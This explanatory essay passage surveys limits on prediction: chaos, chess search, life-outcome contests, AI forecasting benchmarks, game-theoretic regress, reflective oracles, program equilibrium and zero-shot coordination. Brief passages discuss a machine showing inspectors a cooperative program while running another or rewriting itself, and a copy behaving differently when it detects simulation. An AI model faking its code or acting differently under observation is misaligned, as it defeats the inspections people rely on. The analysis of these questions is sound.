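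The formula may overstate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. It implies that good enough instruments could extend a forecast to any horizon, but in the atmosphere errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in precision can add less time than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, no amount of precision would add more than eight. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit on local weather forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data. According to Heninger and Johnson, today's simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. On those figures, even a perfect forecaster would extend useful forecasts by less than a week.

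Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Anyone could have told Napoleon that the winter would be cold during his retreat from Moscow, even though nobody could have told him the temperature on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and that a superintelligence might do so better than people. The two exceptions they give are systems whose statistics drift unpredictably and systems that can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

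Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to manipulate people. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but both acknowledge that it is unsettled whether this matters for the brain as a whole. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that people already manipulate each other without any special intelligence. A swindler only has to foresee that a promise of easy money will probably work, not his victim's every thought.

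### More calculation, smaller gains

Planning far ahead is difficult even without chaos. If a player has 30 possible moves at every turn, looking one turn further ahead means examining 30 times as many positions. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests how much extra calculation helps the chess program Stockfish. For 100 positions from the middle of games, it compares the moves Stockfish chose after searches of different lengths with the three moves Stockfish ranked highest after examining 2³⁴ positions, about 17 billion. Stockfish's choice was among those three no more often after searching a billion positions than after searching eight million.

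The chess experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that superintelligent machines may predict and plan only marginally better than people. It used Stockfish's own longest search as the standard, so it would have missed any mistake that Stockfish made no matter how long it searched. There was reason to suspect such mistakes, because AlphaZero had decisively beaten Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, a result mentioned in the paper itself. Stockfish was also far stronger than any person even when it searched only eight million positions, so its returns from further search diminished well above the human level.

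Sotala makes a similar objection in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. He accepts that noise accumulates and that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, in human societies as well as in the weather. But he argues that a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are near it. Finding out requires looking at how well people do in each field and whether anyone has done better.

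### Predicting how lives turn out

Nobody can calculate λ for a career or an election, because nobody has an equation for either. Researchers can still test how predictable such things are by holding a contest and seeing how well the best entrant does. The Fragile Families Challenge used a long-running study of thousands of families who had a child around 2000 in large American cities. Entrants received data from the child's birth to age nine and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models, and that the best were only slightly better than a simple benchmark.

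The score was *R*², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best *R*² for grades was 0.19, although each team had 12,942 pieces of information per child. Such a model cuts the average squared error by 19 per cent, so its typical error, the square root of that average, is still nine-tenths as large as the error from always guessing the average.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why by interviewing 40 of the families. They split the average squared error into two parts:

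E(*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))².

Here *X* is all the recorded data about a child, *Y* is the child's actual grade average and *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the spread of grades among children with identical records. The second is the learning error, which arises because the model hasn't learned the true average for such children. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

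The interviews turned up many causes of irreducible error. One girl's father died after the period the data covered, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles did his online schooling in the basement for one term and played video games there. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

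*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) stresses that every claim about unpredictability, including the claim that an error is irreducible, is conditional on the information available, so nobody can know how close a model is to the limit of what can be predicted. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) goes further, and infers from the similar errors that hundreds of teams in the contest made about the same families that there is an intrinsic limit no change of algorithm could remove. But the teams had the same data, so they would all have missed the father's death for the same reason. Medical records might have shown that he was at risk. It is much harder to think of any record of a nine-year-old that would have revealed which term he would spend in the basement.

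*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) extended the exercise from the contest's six life outcomes to hundreds, with thousands of models for each, and the models again predicted poorly. These studies are good evidence that clever algorithms can't make up for missing information, but weaker evidence about a superhuman machine, which might gather information that no survey collects.

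### Forecasting public events

Strategists are usually more interested in elections, prices and wars than in one child's grades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit of how well geopolitical events can be forecast, because chance plays such a large part that few of their errors are avoidable. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

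By 2026 AI systems had caught up with the best people on many questions of this kind. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

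In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time. A computer generates ForecastBench's "dataset" questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, and patient work with numbers helps to answer them. The benchmark's "market" questions come from forecasting websites and often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the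 comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

A direct contest had a similar result. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of top AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The AI team scored −1.25 against the professionals (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. Its score in the second quarter of 2025 had been −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

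On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup is an open forecasting contest that lasts about four months, and its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

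*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, that goes beyond these results, which show machines drawing level with people but not outperforming them. If people really were near the limit, machines would be expected to catch up and then stop improving, so the better test is whether machines keep pulling ahead. The scores alone don't show how much room for improvement is left, because even an ideal forecaster scores imperfectly on events that are partly a matter of chance. Someone who knows that an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and says so, will still average a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

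Some evidence suggests that most people, at least, are far from any limit. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Skill and effort therefore made the horizon five times as long. Machines may add more of both. Telling the Future describes their main advantage as the ability to do a week's research in half an hour. For one question about an election in Ethiopia, a system read results published in Amharic.

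Practice may also help AI systems in fields where it has helped people little. Sotala reports a study that found real expertise among weather forecasters and chess masters but little among intelligence analysts and stockbrokers, partly because only some jobs give quick feedback on the same task repeatedly. Unlike a human analyst, who can't forget how a war ended, an AI system can practice forecasting the same past event many times. An AI company can give it only the information available on some past date, let it forecast what followed, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions.

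None of these tests covers the forecasts a strategist most needs. A general deciding whether to blockade a port needs to know what the enemy would do if he did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is studying these questions further with the computer strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Nobody has yet properly tested these systems on forecasts years ahead, which would take years to check.

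### Why a small lead may be enough

Even if physics limits how far anyone can see ahead, a strategist who sees further than rivals can have a large advantage. In the example where errors double every day, a millionfold gain in precision extended the forecast by only 20 days. But if an army can see 30 days ahead and its enemy only ten, it may know 20 days sooner when the mountain passes will open.

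*Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts that a small advantage in foresight can matter a great deal, though this weakens its own conclusion. In one of its examples, a machine that could foresee share prices five seconds before anyone else would dominate trading. The paper also estimates that a chess player who found a better move than the opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

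The value of a small advantage in forecasting depends on how often the contest repeats. A trader who is right 53 per cent of the time, making equal bets at even odds, has a barely noticeable advantage over a coin-tosser on one bet, but about a 97 per cent chance of finishing ahead over 1,000 independent bets. Markets offer thousands of such bets, and a long war includes many small engagements. But a decision to invade is a single bet, so a machine that was slightly better at forecasting could easily start a war and lose it.

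Reacting faster is also an advantage, and it needs no foresight. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed rarely matters outside games such as chess. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. This describes much civilian work reasonably well, but they exclude military AI from their analysis, where an enemy has a strong incentive to attack faster than the other side's people can supervise their tools.

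### Planning around what nobody can foresee

A planner can also look for plans that don't need the forecast. Suppose an army must send supplies in a month's time. The sea route is worth 10 in calm weather and 0 in a storm, and the land route is worth 7 either way. A month ahead, the best anyone can say is that the chance of a storm is one half. The sea route is then worth 5 on average, so the army should choose the land route and get 7. With a perfect forecast, it would choose the sea route in calm weather and the land route in a storm, for an average of 8.5, which is only 1.5 more. If the army can keep both routes ready until a few days beforehand, when the forecast is reliable, and doing so reduces the value by 1, it averages 7.5.

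Several readers replied this way to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. One pointed out that people deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, away from the more chaotic parts of the table. Another suggested that if people had a machine that answered questions honestly, they should ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

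Repeated correction works in a similar way. Suppose again that errors double every day. Each morning, a machine measures a ship's position to within δ and steers it back on course. The remaining error of at most δ grows to at most 2δ by the next morning, when the machine corrects it again. The ship can stay within 2δ of its course for a year. Without correction, even a forecast with an initial error of a millionth of what the captain could tolerate would fail in 20 days. The machine needs only a one-day forecast and a rudder strong enough to correct the error.

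Readers of the essay disagreed about how far such control extends. One called chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push in the right place can have large effects later. Another answered that no agent can control a system further ahead than it can predict. Both have a point. The machine needs a month-long forecast to choose a push today that produces a particular result in a month. It needs only short forecasts if it can make a small correction every day, but if it loses contact with the system for long enough, the errors will grow until it no longer controls the result.

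Ordinary engineering strongly supports this reply where nature is the only obstacle. An autopilot can hold a course without foreseeing every gust, and a city that can't forecast droughts can build a reservoir. Some of these measures also make the future easier to predict, since a city with a good reservoir knows roughly how much water it will have. A machine might try the same with people, for example by disarming a rival whose attacks it couldn't foresee. The evidence is much weaker there, because rivals deliberately resist control and are unpredictable partly because they reason about the machine in turn.

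A machine that can't foresee very far may wait for events before it chooses. Its later moves then depend on facts that don't exist yet, so nobody, including the machine, can list those moves in advance. But if it succeeds in correcting its course as events unfold, the result becomes easier to foresee. The captain of a well-steered ship can say which port he will reach next month without knowing which way he will turn the wheel on Tuesday.

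## Can equally capable strategists predict each other?

Unlike the sea, an enemy would plan around a captain's corrections. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the resulting problem with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where a ship will carry him to safety. As the train leaves, he sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform and expects him to hire a special train and catch up. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and if both men get off at the same station, Holmes will die. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past.

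Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had been cleverer. Moriarty would have expected Holmes to get off at Canterbury, so he would have stopped there too. If Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover. If Moriarty had foreseen that in turn, he would have gone to Dover as well, and so on. Each time either man reasons one step further, his choice of station reverses. Whoever thinks exactly one step further than the other wins, but they can't both do so. If both become more intelligent, they can work through a million steps instead of three, but they have no more reason to stop at the millionth than at the third.

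Morgenstern and von Neumann later treated the chase as a zero-sum game, in which both men should choose at random, as the children do in matching pennies. With the payoffs they assumed, Moriarty catches Holmes 48 per cent of the time. Neither man can predict where the other will get off, though both can calculate the odds of capture.

### How deeply to reason

In some games the regress ends, but knowing where it ends may not help a player predict the others. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. The average can't be above 100, so it makes no sense to guess more than 66.7. If everyone realises this, the average can't be above 66.7, and it makes no sense to guess more than 44.4. After *k* rounds of this reasoning the highest sensible guess is 100 × (2/3)^*k*, which is below 2 after ten rounds. Only 0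 is never ruled out, and everyone guessing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium.

In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments (1995), the average first guess was about 37, so the winning number, two-thirds of the average, was about 24, and anyone who guessed 0 lost. Many guesses were near 33 or 22. Players who guessed near 33 seem to have expected the others to guess at random, which would give an average of 50. Those who guessed near 22 seem to have expected the others to reason their way to 33. A machine able to reason many more steps ahead would still have done best by stopping after about two.

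The best guess changes again if the group contains other machines. Suppose half the players are people whose guesses average 36 and the other half are machines that all guess *x*. The overall average is 18 + *x*/2, and two-thirds of that is 12 + *x*/3. The machines are right if *x* = 12 + *x*/3, which gives *x* = 18. To reach that answer, each machine has to know how people guess, how many of the players are machines, and that the other machines know all this too, none of which it can learn just by reasoning more.

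Arad and Rubinstein devised a similar game for two players. Each asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. In equilibrium, players ask for 17, 18 or 19 about 45 per cent of the time, but in the original experiment about three-quarters of people did. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) instructed language-model agents to reason to different depths and fitted a mixture of them to people's choices in this game. In 1,500 new games, the mixture gave people's first choices 1.38 times as much probability on average as Nash equilibrium did. People's depth of reasoning therefore seems regular enough to be useful in forecasting, but we can't infer from this how deeply a new kind of machine would reason.

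### A prediction that defeats itself

Suppose someone claims to have written a program, P, that can read any other program and predict whether it will show heads or tails. Here is a contrarian program, C, that defeats it:

1. C obtains a copy of its own text. (Programmers know how to write programs that can do this.)
2. C runs P on that text and waits for the prediction.
3. If P predicts heads, C shows tails. If P predicts tails, C shows heads.

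P is wrong about C whichever answer it gives, and if it never answers, it hasn't made a prediction. Improving P doesn't help, because C runs the improved version too. This is called a diagonal argument.

Prediction can also fail when neither program is built to do the opposite of what the other predicts. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that simulation fails when programs need to predict each other. If A predicts B by running B's program, and B predicts A by running A's, then A has to run B running A, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

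The diagonal argument rules out a predictor that gives a definite, correct answer about every program, including programs that can run the predictor to the end before they act. It rules out little else, since most programs aren't built to do the opposite of what is predicted, and two friends who want to meet would be happy to make a forecast come true. A forecaster can also keep the predictor secret so that C can't run it.

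More computing power also helps. If C must act within a second and P needs a minute to answer on C's hardware, C can't wait for the prediction. But a forecaster with a computer a hundred times as fast could run C and see what it does. Two opponents can't both have this advantage over each other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that an agent that learns by updating probabilities usually has to be more powerful than the world it is learning about, which here includes its opponent.

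Finally, the argument is about definite predictions, so P might do better by giving a probability. If P gives heads a probability of one half and C responds by tossing a coin, P is right. But if C responds by always showing heads, P is wrong again, so probabilities don't automatically solve the problem.

### What the players would have to know

Game theorists often predict that rational players will play a Nash equilibrium. In 1995 Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what the players would have to know for this to follow. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities that player assigns to the other's possible actions. If two players each know both players' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

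In matching pennies, Same wins if the two coins match, and Different wins if they don't. Suppose Different thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Same will show heads. She is rational, so she will show tails. Same knows her conjecture and knows that she is rational, so he expects tails and will show tails to match. But Different knows what he expects and that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will show tails, which contradicts her original 60 per cent. The only pair of conjectures that avoids such a contradiction is the one in which each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails.

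With two players, this doesn't require common knowledge, the endless chain in which each knows that the other knows. With three or more, the players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and their beliefs must come from the same starting probabilities. In either case, the theorem assumes that each player already knows what the others expect, which is most of what a strategist wants to find out.

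Real opponents may not agree on which game they are playing. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) represents each player's private view of the game and beliefs about the others' views. Given a surprising outcome, its software finds the mistaken views that would make that outcome rational. This could help a historian explain how a war began. It is less useful for predicting a war, because different mistaken views make different outcomes rational.

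### Learning to predict an opponent

Players who don't know each other's expectations might still learn them by playing repeatedly. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always does what is best given those beliefs. If each player's starting beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using, the players eventually predict each other almost perfectly, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called that small probability a grain of truth.

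To see why a grain is enough, suppose your opponent shows heads or tails according to one of 1,024 fixed rules, and you don't know which. In each round you predict whatever most of the remaining rules say. When you are wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and you cross them out. You can therefore be wrong at most ten times, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Starting with a million rules would add only about ten more mistakes. But as Goyal and Janssen warned, this doesn't help if your opponent's rule isn't on the list.

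The difficulty is finding a list of strategies that includes the best replies to itself. Leike and colleagues give a small example that works, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the two fishing crews' game. Each crew believes the other will hold back until some particular season, or until someone overfishes, and then overfish forever. The best reply is to hold back until the other crew seems likely to overfish soon, and then overfish forever. That strategy is on the list, so both crews have a grain of truth. They end up either holding back forever or both overfishing forever from some season on.

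If we add one more strategy to the list, copying whatever the other crew did last season, the best reply to the longer list is no longer on it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding that reply doesn't necessarily help. Each addition changes what the players believe, which changes their best replies, and the new replies may also be missing from the list.

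In 1997 John Nachbar proved that this problem arises in many repeated games. If both players' beliefs allow for a wide and similar range of strategies, their best replies fall outside that range. Matching pennies illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose neither child randomises and each has learned to predict the other. Different expects Same to show heads, so she shows tails. Same correctly expects tails and shows tails too, so Different's prediction was wrong. The children can't both be rational and both predict correctly unless they randomise.

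Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that in some games where players don't know each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent may learn something from that action and change its own behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

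Suppose each child in matching pennies also gets a tiny private reward for showing heads. A child is willing to choose at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If she thinks the other child is equally likely to show either, the reward makes heads worth slightly more, so she shows heads every time. Once the other child notices and reacts, she has reason to change.

These results don't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because the players in them lack the grain of truth it requires. They also don't show that rational players can never predict each other. The conclusion of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* applies to certain games in which players learn only from each other's observed actions. Players who could inspect each other's payoffs or programs would have more information for predicting each other.

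### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues found a wide range of strategies that contains its own best replies, but only with the help of an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower, and it may return a random answer if the probability is exactly *p*.

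A contrarian program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to show heads, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the contrarian would always show tails, and if it always said no, the contrarian would always show heads, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle says yes with probability *a*, the contrarian shows heads with probability 1 − *a*. When *a* is one half, so is the probability of heads, and that is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. The oracle therefore avoids the diagonal argument by randomizing, without ever giving a false answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can do this for all programs at once.

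With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that includes every strategy an ordinary program could follow and the best replies of agents with beliefs about that same class. Two equally powerful agents can therefore each assign the other's strategy a nonzero probability from the start. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, acknowledged that it hadn't fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, supplied the missing proof that such agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in a known, repeated game. In matching pennies, each agent learns to expect heads and tails from the other with equal probability, which is accurate but doesn't help either of them win.

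If the players don't know the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who repeat a bad pattern forever. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The player who wants the coins to differ wins only a third of the time, and could easily do better. But each player is almost certain that any departure from its pattern will bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither experiments or discovers its mistake. Leike and colleagues proved that players do approach a Nash equilibrium if they occasionally pick one of their hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true.

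No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. A program can calculate better and better approximations to the oracle's answers, but it can't calculate how close they are. The theorems also describe long-run behavior, but two machines in a crisis might have only one round.

A further limitation, more important for strategy, is that every agent has to consult the same oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle effectively selects one for them. The two friends who can meet at the station or the museum would find each other if they shared an oracle, but only because it had selected the place. A shared culture plays the same role for people. Meulemans and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the agreement between their own agents as "precomputed".

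### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 by describing ideal agents that predict both their own actions and everyone else's. An agent that is unsure what it will do can treat its own choice as evidence about how similar agents will choose.

Suppose two copies of one program play a single season on the lake for the same payoffs as before (3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both overfish, and, if only one overfishes, 4 for that one and 0 for the other). If you are one copy and think the other will make the same choice as you with probability *r*, holding back is worth 3*r* and overfishing is worth *r* + 4(1 − *r*), or 4 − 3*r*. Holding back is better whenever *r* is above two-thirds, and for exact copies with the same information *r* is 1.

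Under standard game theory, this calculation is wrong. The other crew's choice doesn't depend on yours, so whatever it does, you get 1 more by overfishing. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent is part of the world it is predicting, and predicts less accurately if it ignores the evidence its own choice provides. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is rational. Two machines could therefore be equally intelligent and face identical payoffs, yet only one would hold back against a copy of itself. To predict them, a forecaster would have to know whether each machine treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's.

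The similarity doesn't need to be exact. Meulemans and colleagues' agents initially give more probability to worlds that are simpler to describe, with each additional bit of description roughly halving a world's probability. If two programs take 1,000 bits each to describe separately but only 1,100 together, because they share most of their parts, a world containing both is about 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as it would be if the programs had nothing in common. So these agents expect others to resemble them even without reading the others' code. This could be relevant to AI systems that companies build from the same underlying model. Expecting resemblance is also risky, because if someone altered how a copy behaves on lakes, it could get 4 by exploiting an opponent that trusted the resemblance.

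These agents inherit most of the oracle's problems. No computer could run them exactly, they all need the same oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to lack a full grain of truth. It is an open question how much that would matter. A real predictor such as a language model avoids the endless regress by answering from what it has learned from data, without simulating its opponent. It can then reason a few steps further to improve the answer, but Meulemans and colleagues point out that this adds computation but no information.

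### Programs that read each other

Machines might also be able to show each other how they will decide. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. He called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium.

Suppose each fishing crew submits this program for a single season: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, overfish." The texts match, so both crews hold back and get 3. If one crew submits anything else, the other's program overfishes, and the crew that switched gets at most 1. Neither crew gains by changing its program, and they cooperate even though they will never meet again. The programs can do this by comparing texts, without simulating each other.

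People can't show anyone the process that produces their decisions. A general can swear to keep a truce, but the oath is separate from whatever makes him keep or break it. A program's text, however, determines its choice and can be copied exactly.

Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both crews submitting "always overfish" is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that many outcomes can be equilibria even when the game is played only once, a result much like the folk theorem for repeated games. A forecaster who knew only that two machines could read each other's code would therefore still have many outcomes to allow for.

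Comparing texts is also fragile. If one crew's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both crews overfish. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it holds back without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice. If both crews use this program, each run starts another, but the chain stops after 1/ε programs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain holds back, and all the others copy it. The two programs don't have to look alike, and if one crew intends to overfish, the other will almost always overfish too.

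In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues took another approach, studying programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb resolves the apparent circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both crews will hold back" were provable, each program would find the proof and hold back, making the statement true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the programs' texts, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both crews will hold back. Both programs find the proof and hold back, even if different programmers wrote them in different styles.

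Neither method is easy to apply to today's AI systems. Their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what such a system will do in a war or a negotiation. Running a copy is easier, but the copy might behave differently if it could tell it was in a simulation.

### Checking the code, and hiding it

All of this assumes that the program a player shows is the one that will run. In Tennenholtz's model the rules guarantee this, because the players hand over their programs and make no further choices. A real machine could show a cooperative program and run another, or rewrite itself after the inspection.

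An imperfect inspection can still make honesty the better choice. Suppose a crew considers displaying a cooperative program while secretly planning to overfish, and inspectors catch such fakes with probability *f*. If the inspectors catch the fake, the other crew overfishes too and the cheat gets 1. If they miss it, the cheat gets 4. Cheating therefore yields 4 − 3*f* on average, compared with 3 for honesty, so honesty is better if the inspectors catch more than a third of fakes. A government would demand a much higher detection rate before relying on inspection to prevent an invasion, because a single failure could do far more harm than the loss of a season's fish.

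A strategist may also have good reasons to keep its code hidden. If the buyer values a mine at 100 and the owner would sell for 60, an owner who could read the buyer's code might hold out for 99. Transparency can also expose weaknesses. KataGo's attackers used its network to find moves that defeated it. In matching pennies, a program that tosses a private coin loses nothing by publishing its code, but it also gains nothing, because the players have no deal to make.

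Two machines might get most of the benefit by revealing only what a particular deal requires. A crew could try to prove that its program will limit its catch if the other does, while keeping the rest of the program secret. If giving such a proof were easy and safe, others would probably suspect that a crew that refused was planning to overfish. But if the same program also handled the crew's pricing and its disputes with other boats, the crew might refuse for reasons unrelated to overfishing.

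## Can machines coordinate with strangers?

Two programs that can read each other's code may cooperate without shared conventions, but most strategists meet as strangers. If coordination needs shared conventions, machines trained separately should do badly together at first, however skilled each is. Researchers have tested this by pairing separately trained machines with no practice and no chance to agree on anything, a problem they call zero-shot coordination.

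### Private codes in a card game

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Each hint uses up a turn, so good players read more into it than it literally conveys.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs by self-play, varying the design of the neural network and the random starting point. The programs averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with each other. A prediction of the mixed teams' scores based only on the programs' skill would have been badly wrong.

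The programs failed because their hints had acquired private meanings. One used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Self-play rewards any code that both partners share, even if an outsider couldn't follow it.

This problem doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game such as heads-up poker, where a minimax strategy limits a player's expected losses against any opponent. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) applied a method related to the one that nearly solved poker to a tiny version of Hanabi, in 30 separate runs. Players from different runs learned different conventions, and those whose conventions conflicted could not work together.

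### Training for a stranger

Hu and colleagues illustrated their remedy with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Programs trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1, but programs from separate runs usually settle on different levers. Two players who each pick among the nine at random average 1/9, or about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that both players can single out without a prior agreement, so choosing it scores 0.9.

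Self-play looks for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the average score when they play together. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, instead maximises

E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged and E is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers, so a program gains nothing by learning to prefer the third from the left. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, which makes it useless to agree that red means "discard".

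Hu and colleagues also tested an extra task, in which a program learns to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard. The last column below is the score with a separately trained partner divided by the score with the training partner.

| Training | With training partner | With separately trained partner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.11 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 0.64 |
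| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 0.73 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 | 0.92 |

The extra task alone helped more than other-play alone, apparently because it made programs act more on what the cards showed and less on private signals. With other-play alone, the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with strangers, while the more complex ones developed different strategies and scored lower with each other. Some kept a secret code that shuffling the colours couldn't break, such as using a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu and colleagues also trained programs to reason about each other to a fixed depth, as players do in the number-guessing game, but these programs didn't cooperate well with strangers.

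Other-play still requires some shared convention. It is a designer's best choice when the partner program's designer uses it too, so the two designers must share a training method even though their programs share no code of signals. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds that other-play may rate several strategies as equally good, in which case the players also need the same rule for breaking ties. For example, after a match in Crawford and Haller's two-button game, both players could repeat their choice or both could switch every round, and relabelling the buttons doesn't turn one plan into the other.

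Programs trained to avoid conventions fail with partners that use them, according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024). Such a machine would coordinate well with others like it but might not fit into a society that already had customs.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who had customs of their own, to play with two programs. The best other-play program, which also had the extra task, averaged 15.75 points with them, and an earlier self-play program averaged 9.15. That self-play program had scored 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point. So programs with very similar training can coordinate fairly well with each other and still coordinate poorly with people.

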